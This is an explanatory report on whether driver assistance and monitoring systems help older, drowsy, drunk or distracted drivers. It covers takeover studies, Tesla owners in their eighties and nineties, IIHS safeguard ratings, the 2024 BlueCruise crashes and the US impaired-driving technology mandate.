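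Knowledge also fades if people never need it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that drivers tend to forget cruise control limitations they haven't experienced. Bainbridge made a similar point about classroom teaching, and concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most training because operators rarely get to practise.

Practice can speed up takeovers. In the 2019 meta-analysis, drivers took over about 1 second sooner the second time than the first, and about half a second sooner when they could see a takeover coming. That could offset much of a 1.5-second delay. But the second takeover usually came soon after the first, and nobody knows how much of the gain would last until a real emergency months later.

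Even drivers who know how to correct a system's error may not do so in time. Paula and colleagues also made the simulated car brake suddenly for no reason, an error that drivers can override by pressing the accelerator. They had told 16 of the 32 drivers about the system, as a car's manual would. Only seven drivers overrode the braking, so at least nine of the 16 who had been told did not.

Drivers need some abilities that lessons can't teach. In a study of people aged 20 to 60, *Highly automated driving* found that working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, was the most important factor in whether they took over without crashing. Hand-eye coordination and driving experience came next.

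Training could still help a driver who reacts slowly by making fast takeovers less necessary. Someone who knows that lane keeping fails at roadworks can switch it off at the first warning sign and steer manually. This works for limits that drivers can predict and see. But a driver with poor contrast sensitivity may know that faded markings are a problem and still not see that they have faded, and a driver with early dementia may forget the rule about roadworks within hours of learning it.

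## Do people use driver assistance to keep driving when they would otherwise stop?

Some people use driver assistance to keep driving when they would otherwise stop, although nobody has published how many. In 2026, reporters and Tesla described people in their seventies, eighties and nineties who rely on the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) because their driving has declined. Surveys find that older drivers in general are more cautious about automation than these users. Whether these users make the roads safer by relying on the system depends heavily on what they would have done without it.

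### What drivers avoid, and whether it is the right thing

Many older drivers limit when and where they drive. Of 72 healthy drivers aged 65 to 85, 60% avoided bad weather, 44% avoided driving at night, 40% avoided rush hour and 15% avoided fast roads, according to Mintz, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Endorsement of Driving Avoidance Behaviors and Cognitive, Physical, and Visual Predictors*.

People sometimes avoid driving for reasons that have little to do with ability. A retired person may stay off the road at rush hour because they don't need to travel then. Vivoda, Molnar and colleagues (2021) note in *Comparing Nighttime to Rush Hour Avoidance as Initial Driving Self-Regulation Behaviors* that most earlier research didn't separate such preferences from deliberate self-regulation.

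The best figures on self-regulation come from LongROAD, an American study that followed drivers who were aged 65 to 79 when they joined. *The Relationship between in-Vehicle Technologies and Self-Regulation among Older Drivers* (Svancara, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2020) counted drivers as self-regulating only if they avoided a situation because of declining abilities or because they no longer felt comfortable or safe in it. Of the 2,990 drivers, 39% avoided bad weather for these reasons, 33% night driving and 10% left turns at junctions without a green arrow.

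The low figure for left turns is worrying because crashes while turning left across traffic are typical of older drivers. Other risky situations are almost impossible to avoid. A University of Iowa study found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals and in crashes involving right turns, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*.

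Self-regulation also follows ability only loosely. In the LongROAD data, women had 2.3 times men's odds of avoiding night driving, and people with incomes above $100,000 had less than half the odds of the poorest group. Drivers aged 75 to 79 had only 1.3 times the odds of those aged 65 to 69. Women's night vision is surely not that much worse than men's, so confidence probably explains much of the difference. *Driving self-restriction and age* found that more than two-thirds of the emergency department patients it studied restricted their driving in some way, and that age alone didn't predict who did. The researchers suspect illness matters more.

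Xu and colleagues report that older people with poor acuity are more likely to avoid driving or give it up, even though acuity predicts crashes poorly. They may be more aware of the problem because a blurred road sign is obvious. Drivers with cataract often avoid driving in the dark or in heavy traffic, but *Speed management across road environments of varying complexities and self-regulation behaviors* cites an estimate that cataract raises their accident risk 2.5 times. These precautions may well help but don't seem to be enough.

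Drivers with dementia can still have some awareness of their difficulties. *Differences in Self-Regulation between Older Drivers with and without Dementia* (Zakrajsek, Molnar and Eby, 2019) compared 16 drivers with dementia and 36 without it. Those with dementia rated themselves lower on remembering things and on concentrating on several things at once. However, people who volunteer for a study of dementia and driving may have more insight than most drivers with dementia.

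### Does assistance loosen these precautions?

Svancara and colleagues tested whether drivers with particular devices avoided fewer driving situations. The clearest result was for phone calls, which distract drivers even when hands-free. After excluding people who avoided calls for unrelated reasons, they found that 83% of drivers without a hands-free phone or voice control system avoided calls while driving, compared with 56% of those with one. The difference remained large after adjusting for age, sex, income and other factors (odds ratio 0.37).

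By the same method, 28% of drivers with satellite navigation avoided driving at night, compared with 37% of those without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.00), which would lower the 37% to about 32%. Navigation makes a night trip easier because the driver no longer has to search for dimly lit signs, but it doesn't help the driver see a pedestrian, and neither did reflector posts on Finnish roads.

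Forward collision warning had no significant link with night driving. However, only 206 people had the system, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 1.3, so the system could have halved the odds of avoiding night driving without the result being significant.

These findings don't establish that the devices changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers asked about devices and habits at the same time, and someone who often drives at night has more reason to choose a car with navigation. They also collected the data between 2015 and 2017, when few participants had even adaptive cruise control. A stronger test would follow people who avoid driving at night and see whether they start after buying a car with partial automation.

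Buying a safer car can be a form of self-regulation. Svancara and colleagues call it life-goal self-regulation because it is a long-term decision, unlike staying home on a rainy evening or leaving a longer gap to the car ahead. The danger is that drivers will rely on the safer car instead of making these other adjustments.

### Teslas for people whose driving has declined

NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) describes Joan Spalding, who is 89 and lives up a steep, winding road outside Denver. She had several minor collisions and then, about two years ago, a serious crash while turning left. Her son Mike suggested a Tesla, and she now barely touches the wheel or pedals. Mike had driven a Tesla for years and had tried the system himself. "It's better than me," he said. He thought the car would protect his mother better in a crash,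 and would also protect other people if it prevented more crashes.

His mother also thinks the car makes safer choices than she would. This is a good reason to want its help, but it makes supervising the car harder for her. Someone who believes the car drives better than they do may hesitate to overrule it, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

*Forget rideshare. How seniors are using Teslas for transportation* (Payne, 2026) describes Dick Amacher, a 78-year-old retired engineer who uses Tesla's driver assistance system for 98% of his driving. He said that it sees stop signs before he does and "will not go through a red light". But NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 after identifying six reports of crashes in which a Tesla using the system ran a red light. Four of those crashes injured someone. The failure is rare enough that Amacher could use the system every day and never see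 it.

In *a new freedom for seniors*, an 85-year-old columnist writes, "I now have a driver." The columnist is still legally the driver, though the phrase is a natural way to describe what the car feels like.

Tesla's marketing encourages such hopes. These are some of the people in its posts and in testimonials that it has shared:

- A 93-year-old woman in San Diego visits her family and runs errands. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) also describes a 93-year-old, presumably the same woman, who can now visit a son 400 miles away.
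- An 87-year-old woman tries a Cybertruck, in a video that Tesla reposted with the message that the system "can give you back your freedom".
- A 71-year-old man bought a Cybertruck and says, "My eyes are getting bad." Landymore (2026), in *Elderly People Who Can’t Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas*, reports that a Tesla account endorsed this video, which says that he would otherwise need someone to drive him.
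- A man with cerebral palsy, a lifelong condition that affects movement, says that he can go wherever he wants. Carscoops reports that Tesla called the system "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road".

Tesla says in a footnote to the 93-year-old's story that the car is not autonomous and that the driver must stay attentive and be ready to take over at any time. The footnote is correct, but the 71-year-old bought the car because his eyesight is failing, and that may also prevent him from meeting these requirements. The man with cerebral palsy may be better able to meet them if he sees and judges the road well, but he would still have to brake or steer in time.

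Three researchers who study drivers and automation are worried. Bryan Reimer of MIT told NPR that the system is impressive and improving, but that he wouldn't drive with it or recommend it to his family. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS said that people learn to expect the car to cope because it is "good enough, often enough", and that impaired drivers may then be unable to take control in an emergency. Birsen Donmez of the University of Toronto thinks older buyers don't know the system's limits. Two personal injury lawyers made similar criticisms to Osmonbekov, though they have a financial interest in crash lawsuits.

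Johnathon Ehsani of Johns Hopkins University said "we know nothing" about how people are using these cars. These stories are individual cases from people who were pleased enough with their cars to talk to a reporter or appear in an advertisement. People who crashed or lost their nerve are less likely to do either. Tesla reports more than 1.7 million active subscriptions, usually at $99 a month, up 67% from a year earlier. It hasn't said how many belong to older people, and it didn't reply to NPR's request for comment.

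The cases also differ in what the drivers would have done without driver assistance. The 71-year-old would apparently have needed other people to drive him, while Amacher would probably have kept driving anyway. It isn't clear what Joan Spalding would have done, and her family may not know either.

### What surveys of older drivers find

Most older drivers own much simpler systems than Tesla's, and many don't use some of them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Older Drivers* (2021) followed 2,374 participants in the LongROAD study for three years. The share with at least one of 15 features rose from 59% to 72%, mostly because people replaced their cars. At the end, an average of about 36% of each feature's owners said they always used it, and 22% said they never did.

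The 15 features include voice control, navigation and automatic parking, so the 22% doesn't mean that a fifth of older drivers ignore warnings of danger. Someone who never uses automatic parking may just park well without it. For collision and lane warnings, the researchers asked about frequency of use only if the driver had said that the warning could be switched off.

Poor instruction could explain some of the disuse. About half of the owners had worked out the features by themselves, and 12% had never learned to use them. *Utilizing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems in Later Life* (St Louis, Eby and colleagues, 2023) reports that over five years of the same study, participants came to own more features but didn't use them more often. Participants used alerts such as blind spot warning more than features that take over part of the driving, such as adaptive cruise control.

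*In ADAS we trust* (Attuquayefio, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) reports an Australian survey of 1,330 drivers aged 60 to 98. Only 2.2% said they didn't use their driver assistance features and 3.1% said they rarely did, most often because nothing had triggered them. The sample was unusual, since people answered online after seeing a newsletter or a Facebook advertisement, and three-quarters were men. Ninety per cent rated their own driving as good or excellent.

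These Australians liked driver assistance but were divided on whether it was trustworthy, and they generally felt uncomfortable with self-driving cars. UNSW's *Do Older Drivers Trust Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems?* suggests that greater trust would help older people use the systems, but the survey data don't clearly support this. *Predicting Use of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems in Older Drivers* (Hansen, Kiely and colleagues, 2024) compared 790 users with 32 non-users. Positive attitudes were associated with more use, but greater trust was associated with slightly less use after controlling for attitudes. The result for trust may be unreliable because there were so few non-users. A campaign to raise trust could also encourage overreliance, so it would be better to teach people when to trust each system.

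Older people outside Australia are also cautious about driver assistance. In *Understanding Elderly Drivers’ Perception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Biassoni and Gnerre (2024) reviewed earlier studies and found that older drivers tend to prefer Level 1 features and doubt the reliability of higher levels.

The surveys and the Tesla stories can both be right, because the surveys mostly covered people who have little need for a car that does the driving. LongROAD enrolled active drivers without significant cognitive impairment, and most of the Australian respondents thought they drove well. Someone who has just had a serious crash may be much more willing to hand over control. Even if only a small share of older drivers did so, that would be a lot of people.

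The LongROAD study could eventually show whether driver assistance delays the decision to stop driving. But in one analysis, *Associations of Frailty Status with Low-Mileage Driving and Driving Cessation*, only 27 of 2,879 people had stopped, which is too few to compare those with and without particular systems. Even with more cases, the technology in new cars would seem to keep people driving longer than it really does, because healthier people are more likely both to buy a new car and to keep driving.

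### How much extra driving cancels the benefit

A safety system that encourages people to drive more can leave them with as many crashes as before. PARTS estimated that emergency braking prevents about 35% of crashes with the vehicle ahead for drivers aged 75 and over. If such crashes make up a quarter of a driver's total, the system prevents about 8.75% of all that driver's crashes (35% of 25%).

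If the driver also covers more miles, the total returns to its old level when:

(1 + extra driving) × (1 − 0.0875) = 1

The extra driving is then 9.6%. For someone who drives 100 miles a week, ten more miles would use up the whole benefit.

This assumes that the extra miles are as safe as the others. If the driver adds trips in the dark that are twice as risky per mile, about 5% more driving is enough. A driver who had avoided driving in the dark for good reason could easily add that much with one evening out a week.

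If extra driving cancels the safety benefit of driver assistance, the outcome isn't necessarily bad for the driver, who has the same number of crashes as before and can see friends in the evening. But other road users share the risk without getting that benefit.

Emergency braking makes a driver somewhat safer than they would be without it. But if that person would otherwise have stopped driving, every crash they have as a driver is one that stopping would have prevented.

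Suppose 100 people with declining abilities buy a car whose systems prevent half of all crashes, and each would have crashed once every ten years without them. If everyone drives the same distance, the effect depends on how many would have given up driving:

| Buyers who would have stopped | Crashes a year without the new cars | Crashes a year with them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 7 | 5 |
| 50 of 100 | 5 | 5 |
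| 70 of 100 | 3 | 5 |

In general, crashes rise if the share of buyers who would otherwise have stopped driving is larger than the share of crashes the system prevents. In the emergency braking example above, the limit is about 9% of buyers. For Full Self-Driving, both shares are unknown. Tesla says the system is far safer than human driving, but outsiders can't verify this, and an average over all users wouldn't apply to people who supervise it poorly.

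The table leaves out the journeys that people still make after they stop driving. In the Alabama study of visual field loss, drivers with field loss caused about 8 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.7 for drivers with full fields. At that rate, a driver with field loss who drives 3,000 miles a year would cause a crash about once every 42 years. With emergency braking that prevents 8.75% of crashes, it would be about once every 46 years.

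If that person stops driving and a relative with full vision drives over to collect them and then drives home, the relative might cover 6,000 miles for the same trips and would cause a crash about once every 62 years. Stopping in this case would prevent only about a quarter of the crashes. The Alabama figures come from 54 people, so the exact result means little, but lifts from family still carry some risk. Taking the bus or making fewer trips would prevent more crashes.

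### What people lose when they stop

Giving up driving can also harm the former driver. *Driving Cessation Is Associated with Poorer Mental Health* (Stinchcombe, Marchese and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,415 former drivers with 44,694 current drivers in Canada. The former drivers had at least twice the odds of depression after adjustment for age, sex, physical health, social support and community participation.

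However, depression may come before people stop driving. In *Health Status and Driving Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, people with diagnosed depression were 3.64 times as likely to stop driving. The Canadian comparison looked at people at one point in time, so it can't show which came first. It could also understate the harm of stopping because it adjusted for community participation. If people become depressed because they can no longer get to their clubs and friends, that adjustment removes part of the effect.

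Stopping driving seems to reduce people's social participation. *Driving Cessation and Social Participation in Late Life* (Qin, 2020) reviewed seven American studies, six of which linked stopping to less of at least one activity, such as volunteering, paid work or seeing other people. The effect is probably worse where there are few alternatives to driving. *Longitudinal Research on Aging Drivers (LongROAD)*, which describes the LongROAD study's design, singles out people who live outside cities.

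Getting a lift from someone else doesn't fully replace driving. *Select physical performance measures and driving outcomes in older adults* cites research in which people who cut back on driving or stopped were at greater risk of worsening depressive symptoms, even if their spouse could drive them. Part of what they lose may be the ability to go out without asking for a lift. The 93-year-old in Tesla's video says she no longer has to wait for someone.

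Robotaxis could solve that problem without requiring a person with poor sight or slow reactions to supervise the car. Tesla is expanding its robotaxi service in Florida, Texas and California, where it competes with Waymo and Zoox. But these services cover limited areas, and Joan Spalding's route home includes a dirt track barely wide enough for two cars. People are also unlikely to use robotaxis for long trips, such as visiting a son 400 miles away.

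Safety may differ between operators too. Osmonbekov cites 14 crashes in 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. That rate is hard to compare with private drivers' rate because they often don't report minor crashes.

Many older people may not want to use robotaxis. Pew Research Center reported in 2022 that 74% of Americans aged 50 and over would probably or definitely not want to ride in a driverless car. Far fewer people had seen one then, so opinions may have changed. An ordinary taxi is a simpler alternative for short trips. The $99 spent on the subscription each month would cover about four $25 rides, not counting the price of the car.

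### What doctors and licensing bodies can do

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors treat any treatable conditions first. Several studies have found that cataract surgery reduces crashes, so someone whose eyesight is getting worse should have an eye exam before choosing a car to compensate. If problems remain, the doctor can suggest safer habits and refer the patient for a practical driving evaluation.

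A doctor who asks only whether a patient feels safe driving at night may get a misleading answer, since the patient may feel safe because the car has been doing the driving. It would help to ask which systems the patient uses, for how much of each trip, and whether they would still make the trip without them.

*A randomized trial to evaluate the effectiveness of an individual, education-based safe transport program* explains that most jurisdictions offer restricted licences, which limit less capable drivers to low-risk situations, such as driving only near home. Tesla's advertising, by contrast, promotes long trips.

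It is hard to find published rules on whether a driver may use assistance during a driving assessment, or whether a licence can require it. Both should depend on what the system does. Emergency braking doesn't change how someone normally drives, so an assessor can leave it on and still see whether the person notices hazards, judges gaps and stays in lane, and any braking by the system during the test is important evidence too.

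Partial automation would hide most of what the assessor needs to see. Suppose it makes one serious mistake every 500 to 1,000 miles. A 15-mile test would include a mistake only 1.5% to 3% of the time, so almost anyone could pass without having to correct one. An assessor could instead test the person's own driving with the system off, then use a simulator to check whether they notice and correct the automation's mistakes. The Florida trial of drivers with Parkinson's is a model for comparing driving with and without assistance on the road.

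A licence that requires automatic emergency braking could make sense for someone who drives adequately but is slow to reach the brake pedal. The system is normally on by default and doesn't need supervision, although it would prevent only some of that person's crashes. A licence that allows someone to drive only with partial automation would be much harder to justify, because the system can hand back control at any moment and the person would then be driving without it, which the licence forbids.

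## Can the car detect a sleepy, drunk or distracted driver, and does alerting help?

Many cars can detect when a driver looks away from the road for several seconds. An alert can get the driver to look up, though often only briefly. Detecting sleepiness is harder, especially when the car is steering. As of February 2026, no production car could measure a driver's alcohol level without the driver doing something, such as blowing into a tube.

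Alerts also help distracted drivers more than sleepy or drunk ones. A distracted driver can look up in less than a second, but a sleepy one has to stop and rest, and a drunk one has to wait for hours. At the rates crash investigators use, a blood alcohol level of 0.15 g/dL takes about 3 to 7 hours to fall to 0.08, the legal limit in most American states. For alcohol, the car would have to prevent or limit driving rather than only warn the driver.

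### What the sensors measure

The simplest way to monitor a driver is to measure torque, the turning force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. Someone reading a phone can still apply that force, but torque readings can show how little a driver is doing. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car's partial automation was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

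A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence. Software estimates the driver's head position and gaze direction, and some systems also measure the eyelids. Morris (2023) reports in *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks* that Tesla added a feature that looks for yawns and blinks as signs of drowsiness.

A car can also infer sleepiness from the way someone drives, because sleepy people tend to drift and then correct sharply. Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a page of the owner's manual, describes a system that monitors both the driver's attentiveness and their driving. It works above 65 km/h, after at least 10 minutes of driving, and only when the car's self-driving feature is off. Ford's drowsiness feature analyses variation in steering, so it works only while the driver steers and, like Tesla's, stops working when partial automation takes over.

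For alcohol, engineers are developing breath sensors, which analyse the air a driver exhales, and touch sensors, which shine light into the skin.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel torque | A pull on the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera, gaze and head position | Looking away from the road | Whether the driver has understood what is there |
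| Camera, eyelids | Closed eyes and long blinks | A driver who is drowsy or drunk with open eyes |
| Driving pattern | Drifting and late corrections | The cause, and any sign of sleepiness while the car steers |
| Breath or touch | Alcohol | Sleepiness, illness and most other drugs |

None of these methods directly measures slow judgement or a missing part of the visual field. A driver with left hemianopia can look straight ahead, and so count as attentive, without seeing a cyclist on the left.

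A camera could also misjudge drivers with disabilities who are paying attention. Someone who has lost half their visual field (hemianopia) and compensates by looking far to the side might seem distracted to Ford's system, which counts the side windows as off the road. A camera might also mistake a drooping eyelid for a closing one. Police officers check for nystagmus, a jerking of the eyes, as a sign of alcohol or sedatives, but some people have it from birth or because of a neurological illness. Software that checked for it could wrongly classify them as drunk.

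### From a reminder to a controlled stop

When a driver doesn't respond to an alert, most partial automation systems make it stronger. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how this works in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. The car has BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which allows hands-free driving on certain motorways.

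The camera system starts a timer when the driver looks away from the windscreen. After 5 seconds, the car displays a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the message comes first and the chime follows 3 seconds later. A driver who still doesn't look up gets a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

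In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in these systems. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) sets out what a system should do when the driver stops paying attention:

- Within 10 seconds, it should alert the driver in two ways, such as a sound and a message.
- Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind of alert or start to slow the car.
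- Within 35 seconds, it should be slowing the car. It should also call for help and prevent the driver from restarting the automation on that trip.

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35. A sleeping driver could therefore hit something long before a system that meets all these limits starts to brake. The final stage is mainly useful for a driver who has lost consciousness on a clear road.

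Of the 14 systems tested, IIHS rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The acceptable one, Lexus Teammate, gave a sound and a message after 4 seconds and started slowing the car after 16. Seven systems didn't give two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the emergency requirements. Three systems took no emergency action even when the driver ignored repeated warnings, so a car with one of them might keep going if the driver had a stroke.

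The overall rating also covers other safeguards, such as whether the automation works when the driver's seat belt is undone. The Mach-E was rated poor, although both of its systems met every requirement for attention reminders. The monitoring tests included a blocked camera, a driver looking down and a driver holding a phone-sized foam block. They didn't cover drunkenness or closed eyes, so even a good rating wouldn't show that a system can detect a drunk or sleepy driver.

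IIHS expected carmakers to improve their systems quickly through software updates. But its *News releases* list no second round of these ratings up to May 2026, and it had announced none by late October. The 2024 results may therefore be a poor guide to cars on sale now.

### What drivers learn from the reminders

In one study that the NTSB cites, drivers using systems that require hands on the wheel got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

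In a month-long study of 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot, drivers learned to respond faster to attention reminders, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the study. But the drivers also looked away more and spent more time on other activities. IIHS reports that many of them mastered the timing of the reminders and that some used this skill to carry on with whatever was distracting them.

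A carmaker that judged its reminders only by how rarely they escalate would have counted this as a success. IIHS president David Harkey said that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do."

It is harder to prevent a gaze camera's alerts by nudging the steering wheel, but a driver can still prevent them by glancing briefly at the road. In the Mach-E, looking at the road for 0.2 seconds resets the 5-second timer. A driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time.

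A 0.2-second glance is unlikely to reveal a hazard. NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. To detect hazards with 80% accuracy, younger people needed about 0.25 seconds and older people about 0.45. Real hazards are much rarer, and people miss more of them when they don't expect any. In another experiment, in which only 1% of scenes had a hazard, people with a brief view missed 57% of the hazards. A reset after 0.2 seconds is therefore too soon for everyone, particularly older drivers.

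### The 2024 BlueCruise crashes

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how a driver can fail to watch the road without setting off an alert. In both, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

In San Antonio, Texas, a 44-year-old man was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen when the car hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver died. The car had alerted the man twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road between and after those looks for at most 0.4 seconds each time. The software classed him as attentive throughout those 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence.

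The second alert came early enough for the driver to prevent the crash. At 74.7 mph, the car was then about 267 metres from the Honda. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 130 metres to stop. The alert seems to have made him look up, since the alerts stopped escalating, but he then went back to the screen.

An earlier alert might not have helped, because he had already looked back at the screen after two alerts. It would probably have been better to continue the second alert until he had watched the road for two full seconds, which would have given him more time to notice that the Honda wasn't moving.

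The camera's only saved image of the driver, from 2 seconds before impact, shows him wearing glasses, with his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. The NTSB found no evidence that he was tired, and a single image may have caught a blink. Ford designed the camera system to detect only distraction, so it would not have identified him as drowsy even if he had been.

Alcohol may have contributed to this crash too. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was 0.326 g/dL, about four times the Texas legal limit of 0.08. The NTSB couldn't determine why he had stopped in the lane, but it may have been because he was drunk. Police at the scene found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking.

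Eight days later in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when she hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped to help a broken-down Toyota in front of him. Both men died. NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL. She had also used cannabis, which may have impaired her further. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when Newsday reported on NTSB's findings.

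The camera system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds before the crash. But an image from 2 seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone there. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the road, because the camera sits on the steering column and can't detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

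This proves that the system could miss a phone there, but not that she was reading one. Investigators didn't have access to her phone, and records show no call or text at the time of the crash. A drunk driver can also watch the road and still respond too late, and no gaze camera would detect that. A system that detected the alcohol and kept the car from starting would have prevented this crash whether or not she was using her phone.

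NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation, and named alcohol impairment as part of the probable cause in Philadelphia. It recommended that Ford's new cars count repeated short glances and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it. Ford replied that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. That is compatible with NTSB's criticism, which is mostly about the design, because a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds was working as Ford intended.

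### Stricter rules in Europe

The EU has required a distraction warning in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The system must monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, whether the driver or the car is steering. The United States has no such requirement.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, sets more detailed standards. They are voluntary, but a car needs a system that tracks the driver's eyes to get a top rating. NTSB's report compares the standards with the Ford system:

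| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP standard |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they add up to 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Missed | Detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, well over the European limit. A system built to that limit should have warned him about his repeated glances away, unless he looked back at the road for 2 seconds often enough to keep resetting the count. The object that may have been the Philadelphia driver's phone was in roughly the position that Euro NCAP's standard covers.

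The stricter count could cause problems for some impaired drivers. Someone with hemianopia who looks repeatedly to the blind side in town could reach 10 seconds in 30 if the software treats the side windows as off the road. That driver would get a warning for scanning properly, and might respond by scanning less or switching the warning off.

### Tesla's suggestion to drowsy drivers

In September 2025, Tesla drivers began to see messages suggesting that they turn on Full Self-Driving. The messages appear when the car detects drowsiness or gives several lane departure warnings, according to CleanTechnica (2025). MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025) quotes one: "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused." Futurism reports that owners saw the messages on the car's central screen. A hacker who studies Tesla's software also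 found the change in its code.

The older message in Tesla's manual tells the driver to take a break, but even this is mild, since the manual says only that the driver "may consider stopping and resting before continuing". The alert clears when the signs of drowsiness disappear, so a driver might be able to clear it by sitting up and steering carefully for a while.

A reasonable argument supports the new message. A tired driver on a motorway can't stop at once, and the next exit may be 15 minutes away. Until then, a car that holds its lane could be safer than a person who keeps drifting out of it. If the driver falls asleep, the car may also be able to slow down and stop. In IIHS's 2024 tests, Full Self-Driving came close to meeting the requirements for attention reminders.

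A drowsy driver cannot supervise the car well and may need to keep steering to stay awake. According to Tesla's manual, turning on self-driving turns off the drowsiness warning, although the car still checks the driver's attention in other ways. The NTSB says drivers should not rely on driver assistance systems to make up for tiredness, distraction or impairment.

The larger danger is that the message persuades people not to stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 drowsy drivers get an alert. If it is the older message suggesting a break, 30 stop and 70 drive on. If it offers automation, only 10 stop and 90 drive on. The automation would then have to make each of those 90 drives at least 22% safer to match the older message. If those drivers also went twice as far because they felt safe, it would have to make each mile 61% safer. To compare the two messages, Tesla would need to know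 how many people stop after each one.

Landymore reports that in October 2026, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit a police car at the scene of an earlier crash and seriously injured two officers. The driver had allegedly fallen asleep. Landymore doesn't say whether the car had shown the driver the message, so the crash isn't evidence about the message's effect.

A safer message would offer a tired driver help only as far as the nearest place to stop. The car could set a route to a rest area, hold the lane on the way there, and then keep the automation off until the driver had taken a break. The driver would still benefit from lane keeping, but the message wouldn't suggest that a tired person can finish the journey.

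### Alcohol and the American mandate

The case for a car that intervenes is strongest for drunk driving. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 g/dL, about 30% of all road deaths. An IIHS analysis found that equipping every vehicle with technology that stops such drivers would save more than 10,000 lives a year (IIHS, 2025).

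In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology to prevent impaired driving in new passenger cars. The technology can measure whether the driver is over the alcohol limit, monitor the driver's performance to identify possible impairment, or do both. It must work passively, which NHTSA interprets as requiring no direct action from the people in the car, and it must prevent or limit driving when it detects a problem.

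NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for the rule. It has asked for comments and expected to finish analysing them by November 2026, but NTSB found no planned date for a proposed rule. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off money for the rule (Hoodline, 2026). Critics worry about surveillance, false alarms and cars that won't move in an emergency.

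The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving says the technology "already exists today", but NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), says it isn't ready. The disagreement is partly about what counts as existing. Several states are testing breath sensors in government vehicles, but drivers have to direct a breath at those versions. Two reviews that NHTSA published in 2024 found no commercially available product that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately.

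As with collision warnings, most of a drunk-driver detector's alarms can be false even if its error rate is small, because nearly all trips are sober. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA says that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year. If every car had one and tested the driver once per trip, one error per 1,000 trips would add up to about 227 million a year, which is above NHTSA's range.

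The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that Americans drove while impaired by alcohol 127 million times in 2020. A system that correctly classified 99.9% of both drunk and sober trips would stop nearly all of those trips, along with about 227 million sober ones. Only 36% of the trips it stopped would involve a drunk driver. For that share to reach 90%, the system could stop no more than about one in 16,000 sober trips.

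A second test would reduce the problem. If drivers who failed the first test had to blow into a sensor, and that sensor wrongly failed 1% of sober people, the 227 million errors would fall to about 2.3 million. This estimate assumes the two tests don't fail for the same reasons. The breath test might not satisfy a law that requires passive detection, but only a small share of sober drivers would have to take it.

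Stopping a moving car is harder. NHTSA warns that stopping in a traffic lane can have serious unintended consequences, and the San Antonio crash shows what can happen to a car stopped on a motorway. Detecting alcohol before the car sets off is much safer.

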